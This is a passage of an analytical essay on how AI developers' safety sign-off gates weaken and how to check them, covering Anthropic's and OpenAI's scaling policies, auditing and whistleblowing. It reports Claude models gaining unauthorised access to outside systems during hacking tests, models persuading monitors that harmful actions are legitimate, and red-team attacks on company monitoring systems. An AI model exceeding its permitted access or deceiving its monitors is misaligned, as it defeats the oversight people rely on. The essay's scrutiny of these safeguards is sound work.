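To catch the bias early, testers can record each close call, and which way it went, as they make it. If the calls are toss-ups, eight or more of the nine will favour the launch only about 2% of the time. A lopsided tally is a good reason to give the same evidence to someone who doesn't know the launch date, though it doesn't prove bias, since the calls may not have been as close as staff thought.

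### Meeting the letter of a rule

Karnofsky warns that staff who consider a safety measure unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. A deadline makes this more likely, because satisfying the wording is often quicker than achieving the purpose. For example, Anthropic's early rule that staff test models every three months led teams to test more often instead of more thoroughly.

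In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5% to 10% of employees to do security or "security-adjacent" work. A company could easily meet that figure without improving security, by relabeling existing jobs. In a company of 2,000 people, the minimum would be 100. A manager with 70 security staff could hire 30 more, or could decide that 30 people who maintain servers already do security-adjacent work. There is no evidence that Anthropic relabeled jobs this way.

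Rules flexible enough to let staff replace a poor test also let them drop a good one that is inconvenient. The usual argument for flexibility is that staff need it to pursue a policy's purpose directly, and Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance supports this. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy listed for testing autonomy with tasks they thought were better. Anthropic counted the change as a shortfall because, on one reading of the policy, it required a formal amendment first. The company concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track compliance better.

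An early sign that a gate is weakening is that people start asking whether a measure counts toward passing it instead of whether it would stop an attacker. A company can also compare results on the required test with results on one the team hasn't seen. If filters stop 99% of the attacks on the required test but only 80% of new ones, the team has probably built them to pass the test.

### Rules that change just before they apply

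Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic counted as sophisticated any insider who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, regardless of skill. It called the change a "minor revision", but whether it was minor depends on how many employees had such access, which the company did not say.

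Missing the old standard would have been expensive for Anthropic. It would have had to pause training on any model at least as capable as Opus 4 until it met the standard, and either protect the weights by some temporary means or delete them.

Anthropic may have met the old standard and wanted a clearer one. However, some staff had read the goal as covering employees with access to the weights, which Karnofsky thought unrealistic. On the day of the release, Anthropic listed defences against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it still had to improve. It is therefore plausible, though not established, that the company changed a standard it was about to miss.

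Anthropic argued that novices would more likely use a shared jailbreak than stolen weights, and said that the main danger from models that automate research was sabotage by the models themselves inside the company. This defence has a gap, because the standard still covered organised criminals, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. If a company can't stop an employee with access from stealing the weights, it may not be able to stop a criminal logged in as that employee.

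The timing alone is weak evidence. If a company has four major releases a year, about 9% of days fall in the eight days before a release, so a change made for unrelated reasons will sometimes fall there too. This change deserves more suspicion because it loosened a standard that no earlier model had needed to meet.

Anthropic had also made a convenient change earlier. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but it dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its safety policy, seven weeks before releasing Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete, noted that the main version history didn't mention the removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it. Anthropic replied that the policy still defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that changes went through a set process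 ending with the board. Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching those thresholds.

The early sign of this problem is an amendment first proposed after staff have begun to expect a failure. Companies could make such amendments visible by recording when each one was first proposed and which unreleased models it would affect.

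### Rules that depend on a rival

A company can also write a clause into its safety rules that lets it loosen them later. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it was published. Anthropic has had a clause about competitors since 2023, and Williams and Freund describe how it grew.

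| Policy | When the company may lower or omit safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Narrow by design |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Confirm it rigorously, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
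| Anthropic, 2026 | Stricter future safeguards are recommendations from the start | Adopt them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |

The defence is that strict safeguards at one company do little good once a similar model is available elsewhere without them. OpenAI's conditions for adjusting its safeguards are also more demanding than critics sometimes acknowledge. Rigorous confirmation would be difficult, since Karnofsky says a company can hardly tell what protections its competitors have, or even how capable their internal models are. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment publicly.

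But OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a lot and still be "more protective" than the worst rival. If its safeguards rate 90 on some scale and a careless rival's rate 40, OpenAI could go down to 41. The condition about overall risk can also fail when several companies apply it separately. If the careless release creates a 1% chance of catastrophe and ten other companies each add 0.1 percentage points, each company can call its own addition small even though together they double the risk to 2%.

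The sign to watch for is a launch file that devotes more space to competitors' models than to the company's own safeguards.

OpenAI planned to revise its framework before any model reached Critical. The timing was awkward because the strictest rule, a halt to development, would first apply at that level. Announcing a revision a year ahead is more honest than making one by surprise, but the people rewriting the rule would still be doing so when they were under the most pressure. In the end, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework.

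### Exceptions that become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joints of the booster rockets against hot gas. The designers had expected no damage to the rings, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that the seals still had a sufficient safety margin and accepted the risk. They reasoned the same way when later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return seemed to prove them right. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold forecast for the morning. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

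Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures, rather than knowingly breaking rules to stay on schedule. Years of production pressure had already shaped what they considered an ordinary risk, so an investigator looking only for rule-breaking would have missed the problem.

Anthropic's 2024 review mildly resembles this. The company found four shortfalls, judged that each posed minimal risk, and relaxed or clarified several of the rules involved. It had technical reasons, as NASA's engineers did, and it published the shortfalls itself. One review also doesn't establish a pattern. Chris Painter of METR saw a larger danger in version 3 of the policy, which relies less on fixed thresholds. He told TIME, in remarks reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises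 slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

The comparison with Challenger fails in several places. NASA flew the same kind of joint repeatedly, and it inspected the seals after recovering the boosters. An AI company releases a different model each time, so a run of safe releases is even weaker evidence about the next one. The company may also never see the damage, because someone who uses a model to plan an attack can leave no trace that staff recognise. AI safeguards also face attackers who look for the weakest filter, a threat the shuttle's seals didn't face. NASA's engineers knew that the seals weren't supposed to burn, while AI developers still disagree about what a safe test result looks like, so departures from one are harder to notice. And Anthropic gave up its pause commitment openly after a long internal debate, whereas Vaughan described a drift that went unnoticed.

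An early sign that a gate is weakening is that someone asks for an exception mainly on the grounds that the last one did no harm. By the third such request, the company should either fix the problem or argue openly for a different rule.

### The dispute over the promise to pause

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed the implied commitment to pause alone if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable. Karnofsky argued that a lone pause would achieve little because the evidence of danger was ambiguous, so other developers would not follow, and some would use the pause to raise money and recruit. He also thought a company near the front of a race was in a better position to propose that everyone stop. He did not rule out a pause, but he doubted that anyone could specify the right circumstances well enough to promise one in advance. Anthropic clarified in April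 that it remained free to pause.

His other main argument was that such an extreme penalty distorts the assessment that triggers it. He had pushed for the change since February 2025 and thought that waiting until the commitment was about to apply would send other companies a worse message.

Karnofsky also predicted that no leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Events since then only partly support him. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, though this followed a break-in, and Anthropic later held back a new model for six weeks. A single company can evidently withstand a short delay, but neither case shows what would happen if one stopped for a year.

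Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, then came to support it with reservations. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the commitment and later invoke the escape clause, which would reward staff for arguing that the company's added risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They preferred the last option, but they feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They also thought that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic was obliged to campaign harder for regulation.

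In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that it was better to admit the change than to hide it, but he accused Anthropic of breaking promises people relied on. He cited an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked a critic for doubting that the policy set out when the company would pause, and called the conditions "very clear". Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

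The charge has support from inside Anthropic. Drake Thomas, an employee who favours version 3, conceded that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who worried about safety. Anyone who took a job partly because of the promise can't undo that decision, however good the reasons for changing the policy.

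As Anthropic's defenders say, the old promise was always conditional. It let Anthropic proceed if a rival had reached a threshold first, or was about to, and Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. But Mowshowitz points out that version 3 lets Anthropic proceed without meeting those conditions. Even if Anthropic was right to drop the promise, it may still have been wrong to let people believe it was firmer than it was.

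### Embarrassment compared with a halt

Dario Amodei originally argued that the policy would constrain teams with other priorities. Under version 3 of the policy, if Anthropic misses a goal on its public Roadmap, it has to admit the failure but doesn't have to stop anything. Karnofsky thinks this can still work. In his view, the old policy was effective mostly because everyone knew leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met objections and might have to answer to a senior manager. He expects that a missed goal would still embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count in performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the threat of a halt, and that it is unclear whether it is strong enough.

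In the first section's example, a team could spend $1.5 million on filters at the start or risk a block. A blocked team would lose $12 million in revenue and still have to pay for the filters, for a total of $13.5 million. Building the filters early was therefore worthwhile if the chance of a block was above about 11%. If there is no block, and a missed goal instead costs the team the equivalent of $2 million in bonuses, budget and reputation, the team is better off skipping the filters unless it expects to face that penalty at least 75% of the time.

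Embarrassment will deter a team from missing a safety goal only if that team is almost certain to be embarrassed. If the company promotes the product manager for launching on time and admits the failure in a report four months later, the team has faced no consequence.

A halt deters nobody if leaders would never impose it. At $2 million a week, a two-year halt costs $208 million, but if the team sees only a 1% chance of it, the expected cost is about $2 million. A six-week delay costs $12 million, and at a 50% chance the expected cost is $6 million. The shorter delay is therefore the stronger deterrent. It also puts less pressure on the people who grade the tests, because less depends on the result. This supports Karnofsky's complaint about extreme penalties, but it is a reason to shorten the block rather than remove it.

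Mowshowitz also argues that public anger deters companies from breaking commitments, so it is odd to cite that anger as a reason to make fewer of them. In the second part of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he objects that the new policy has no gate before deployment, and he worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write procedures for pausing training, rehearse them and warn staff that pauses might happen. He found no replacement for these duties. A company could keep rehearsing without promising to pause, and the practice would make even a short delay easier.

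Modest constraints could give the gate some of the force it lacks. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic require the board's approval before deploying a model above a set level of capability, so that a product team would have to convince the board first. They also suggest committing to minimum staffing or spending on the Roadmap's goals, so that the team couldn't quietly borrow the engineers a safety goal needs.

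### How to change a rule honestly

Karnofsky is right that a policy nobody can revise will keep its mistakes, and the first drafts of these policies had many mistakes. Critics who treat every change as a betrayal give companies a reason to promise less. The procedure for changing a rule should let companies correct mistakes easily without giving them an easy way to escape a requirement.

People who rely on a rule need notice before a company loosens it. Version 3 took effect on the day Anthropic published it. Employees had more warning, since Thomas says they could follow early discussion of the idea from January 2025 and read similar drafts for at least three months. Anthropic could have given outsiders 60 days to object.

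The company should also explain why it weakened each promise and say whether it could have met the old version. Anthropic explained version 2.2 in a changelog but didn't say whether it could have met the previous version's requirements. That information would have settled most of the suspicion about Opus 4.

Readers then need to compare the old text with the new. When Anthropic updated its policy page in May 2026, it linked marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table listing every old promise as kept, changed or dropped would be more useful. It would also have made the missing promise about ASL-4 easy to see.

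Finally, a looser rule should not apply to a release that is already pending. Each model can stay under the rules in force when its testing began. Banning changes during a pending release would freeze the policy, because companies now release models so often that some release is nearly always pending. If Anthropic had published version 2.2 on 14 May with 60 days' notice, the new security standard would have covered models whose testing began after 13 July, and Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one. Stricter rules can take effect at once, because the delay is only needed to guard against weaker ones.

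A few days before a launch, a company sometimes finds that it can't meet a rule it now considers mistaken. It can then ask for an exemption for that one model, with a named approver, a published reason and an expiry date. The rule still applies to the next model, and outsiders can see that this one launched without meeting it.

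## Checking that the gate works

Safety sign-off can become a formality even if a company's written rules stay the same. Testers still run the tests, reviewers still meet and an executive still signs the form, but a dangerous model would also be approved. This failure is hard to detect because most models are harmless, and a working gate would approve them too.

An employee can sit in on a review and see whether anyone has read the file. A board member rarely attends reviews but can ask for any file. Outsiders have only the published reports, the dates on them and whatever an auditor is allowed to tell them.

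### Six measures and how they mislead

| Measure | Encouraging sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Releases held or changed | Some launches move, or gain limits and repairs, because of a review | Teams that prepare early rarely need a hold, and a company can "hold" a launch that was late anyway |
| Problems found after approval | Few, and each one leads to a new test | Nobody may have looked |
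| Time allowed for review | Reviewers keep their full time when training runs late | The days may include waiting for access or for a working model |
| Overrides | Rare, with written reasons | Reviewers may have stopped objecting |
| Open exemptions | Most expire on time | The number also falls if the company loosens the rule, so that nobody needs an exemption |
| Staff who can state the rules | People outside the safety team know who can stop a launch | Staff can memorise a rule that has never affected their work |

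The number of holds is easy to misread. Suppose a company has held none of its 30 launches. A gate that holds 10% of launches on average would produce that record about 4% of the time, and one that holds 5% would produce it 21% of the time, so the record is compatible with a true hold rate of up to about 10%. The record also doesn't show whether any of the 30 launches should have been held, and if none should have been, a perfect gate would have the same record as no gate.

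A board member can learn more by reading the files on past approvals. If 3 of the 30 approvals rested on incomplete evidence, a random sample of ten files has a 72% chance of including at least one of them. The board member has to choose the sample, since managers could leave those three out. For each file, the board member can ask the people who approved the launch what test result would have changed their decision. If they can't name one, the approval was probably a formality.

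The number of problems found late depends on how thoroughly anyone searches for them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them access to the open internet. Staff found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling files to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, so the count rose because the search had improved, not because the model had become worse.

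The staff survey suggested in the first section came up in an online discussion of the Anthropic founders' conversation. It would also ask employees what happens when a model reaches a threshold and who decides. Daniela Amodei set a similar standard in the founders' conversation, saying everyone in the company should be able to state the policy's top goals and the current safety level.

Such a survey is easy to get wrong. If 100 of 500 employees reply and 80 of them know the rules, the share across the company could be anything from 16% to 96%, because people who ignore the policy may also ignore the survey. Missing answers can also be miscounted. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey about what its models could do.

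### Planting faults on purpose

A company can test whether its reviewers would notice a dangerous model before it has one. Someone outside the review team can prepare a launch file with a known fault and send it through the normal process. The file might contain results from an older version of the filters, a log with a failed run removed, or a pass mark that someone lowered after seeing the scores. Reviewers should know that these tests happen, but not when. The release system must block any launch from a planted file, so that a missed fault never reaches customers.

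Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults, or 90%. With so few faults, the 95% interval for their true catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%. If the same reviewers found 12 real faults over the year, they would have missed about one more at a 90% catch rate, but five or six at 68%. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 94%, though few companies have enough launches to plant 200 faults in.

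Real faults may also be harder to spot than planted ones, because whoever invents the faults will tend to choose kinds the company already knows about. Nobody would have planted flattery in a launch file at OpenAI before the GPT-4o update, for example. Copying faults from other companies' published failures helps a little. The test should also include files without faults, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch 20 faults out of 20.

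The company then has to check what happened after reviewers caught each fault. If reviewers catch 90% of faults and managers act on 80% of their objections, the gate stops only 72% of faults.

Anthropic's search for hacking incidents allows a rough version of this calculation. After finding the fourth incident, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 40%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

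Outsiders have run more demanding tests of the systems that monitor AI agents inside companies. METR's *Updates* list two from 2026. In March, a METR employee reported on three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week test that one of its staff ran at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both tests found several weaknesses that were new to the testers. A successful attack is stronger evidence than a planted fault that went unnoticed, because nobody inside the company chose where to look. But a list of weaknesses doesn't show how often the monitors would catch an ordinary failure.

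### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

In May, METR published its review of the February report's argument that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR saw some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim. It found that the staff survey was too small and too coarse, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It relied on evidence that emerged after the model's release, too late to help with a release decision, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated research in an important field.

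The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's case in the August report that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and the researchers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft.

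*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, describes what METR's reviewers found. They agreed that the risk was low on 15 July, the date the report covers, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and they were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a high risk. For example, one benchmark was supposed to show whether models could evade monitoring inside the company, but it didn't cover a model persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, which models had since done in real incidents. The reviewers recommended testing the monitoring system by attacking it from end to end.

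If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk is low whether or not anyone could have stopped its release, so the review is not evidence that the gate works. It is more useful as a warning that Anthropic may have to rely on its safeguards and detection methods once models become more capable.

In November, METR published two more documents, this time with much wider access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in the filing mentioned earlier that it had met its threshold for faster AI research. An outside reviewer had therefore publicly raised the possibility of a crossing before the company announced one. But the review appeared almost four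 months after the date it covered, so it could not have affected the original decisions about the July models.

SecureBio did a trial review of the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February report. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk from known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from new ones was low but quite uncertain. The review took far longer than the three to eight days that some evaluators have had to test a model before launch.

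### What an auditor cannot see

In October, Anthropic sorted its arrangements with outside evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
| 3 (METR's embedded team of six) | Roughly what the company's own risk assessment staff see | The same as in tier 2 |

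Even in tier 3, the team does not receive customer data or legally privileged material, and it normally doesn't receive details of the models' architecture. Anthropic argues that evaluators also work with other companies and might leak these details by accident, and that the architecture seldom matters for judging risk. The restriction on customer data could matter more for checking a gate, because without that data an auditor would struggle to find out whether a customer with an exemption from the weapons filters had misused the exemption.

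An auditor who sees only some of the evidence can judge whether it supports the company's conclusion, but not whether the company chose it fairly. If the company hands over only the test run that went well, the auditor will find no mistake in it. The auditor therefore needs access to the system that recorded the tests, or at least a numbered list of every run.

An auditor may also see evidence that the public cannot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have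 to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

Some evidence suggests that missing information can make a public report too reassuring. The internal version of the August report described past examples of worrying model behaviour and how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. They urged Anthropic to publish four of the items it had withheld.

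Anthropic makes the final decision on whether information belongs to a category it can remove, but evaluators in the top two tiers can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified. That right is valuable because an outsider who knows that important evidence is missing can at least lower their confidence in the conclusion.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in certain circumstances. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to request a review and approve the reviewers makes it harder for executives to avoid scrutiny or choose a friendly reviewer. But if the reviewers find a serious mistake, the executives or the board still decide whether to act.

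Another weak point is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it is directly funding evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture. One client's fees may not make a firm that size dependent, but the team doing the work could still worry about losing the contract. Anthropic says evaluators should eventually be paid from a pooled fund or by government, but neither arrangement exists yet. METR and other non-profit evaluators are discussing using their own funds for some embedded work.

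In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

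The dates make it easy to see whether a company has kept its word, but hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee a useful audit. A company could meet the deadline with a narrow contract that lets it choose the evidence and approve the report. The auditors will also start work before the standards for internal controls are due. If companies publish the contracts, readers will learn more from the terms than from the announcement.

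Legal checks have a similar limit, because a regulator can only enforce what the binding document contains. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its RSP. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that this framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may well be useful when technology changes this fast, but outsiders should not assume that every promise in the RSP is legally enforceable.

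### Staff who speak up

Employees often know that a review was rushed long before an auditor does, and a gate that managers can quietly bypass may still work if an employee reports the bypass. Suppose five people notice a skipped test and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report drops to 41%.

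California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks from retaliation if they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

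The protection has gaps. An engineer on the product team who notices a missing test may not count as someone responsible for safety risks, although California's general whistleblower law could still apply. A fault like GPT-4o's flattery would probably not qualify as a catastrophic risk. And private evaluators such as METR are not among the recipients listed in the law.

That last gap became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

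The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. A company has a legitimate reason to protect confidential information, and its safety staff have a duty to protect it too. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who don't know exactly which disclosures were forbidden may tell evaluators less. Clear rules would reduce that risk. Anthropic, for instance, encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, apart from the listed exclusions. OpenAI could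 publish its own rules for talking to evaluators, and an independent person could check whether the dismissals were consistent with them.

A company can also measure whether staff feel able to report problems. It could describe a skipped test in an anonymous survey and ask staff whether they would report it, to whom, and what they think would happen to them if they did. The number of actual reports is a less reliable measure, since a company may receive none either because it has no problems or because staff are afraid to report them.

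### A checklist for public documents

Someone with no access to a company can still ask these questions of its framework, model reports and announcements:

- Does the framework state a test, a pass mark and a consequence, or only a promise to assess the risk?
- Who makes the final decision, and can anyone who doesn't answer to that person delay it?
- Do the rules cover internal use, updates and partners' platforms?
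- Has the company described a release that it held or changed, with the reason? A delay that it explains only as "more safety work" is weak evidence.
- How many working days did outside testers have with the model that shipped, and did any of them say it was too few?
- Does the report include failed tests, dissent and dangers that nobody tested for?
- When someone found a problem after launch, did the company add a test for it?
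- How many exemptions are open, and how many has the company renewed more than once? Few companies publish this, so a missing figure is common and doesn't set one company apart.
- Who chose and paid the outside reviewer, and could the company veto the findings? Look for a statement from the reviewer, not just from the company.
- What evidence did the reviewer not see, and what did the company remove before publication?
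- Did the review come before the decision or months after it?
- Can staff report a breach to someone outside management, and do written rules say what they may tell an evaluator?
- Which of the promises could a regulator enforce?
- What has the company changed since the last version, and was a release pending at the time?
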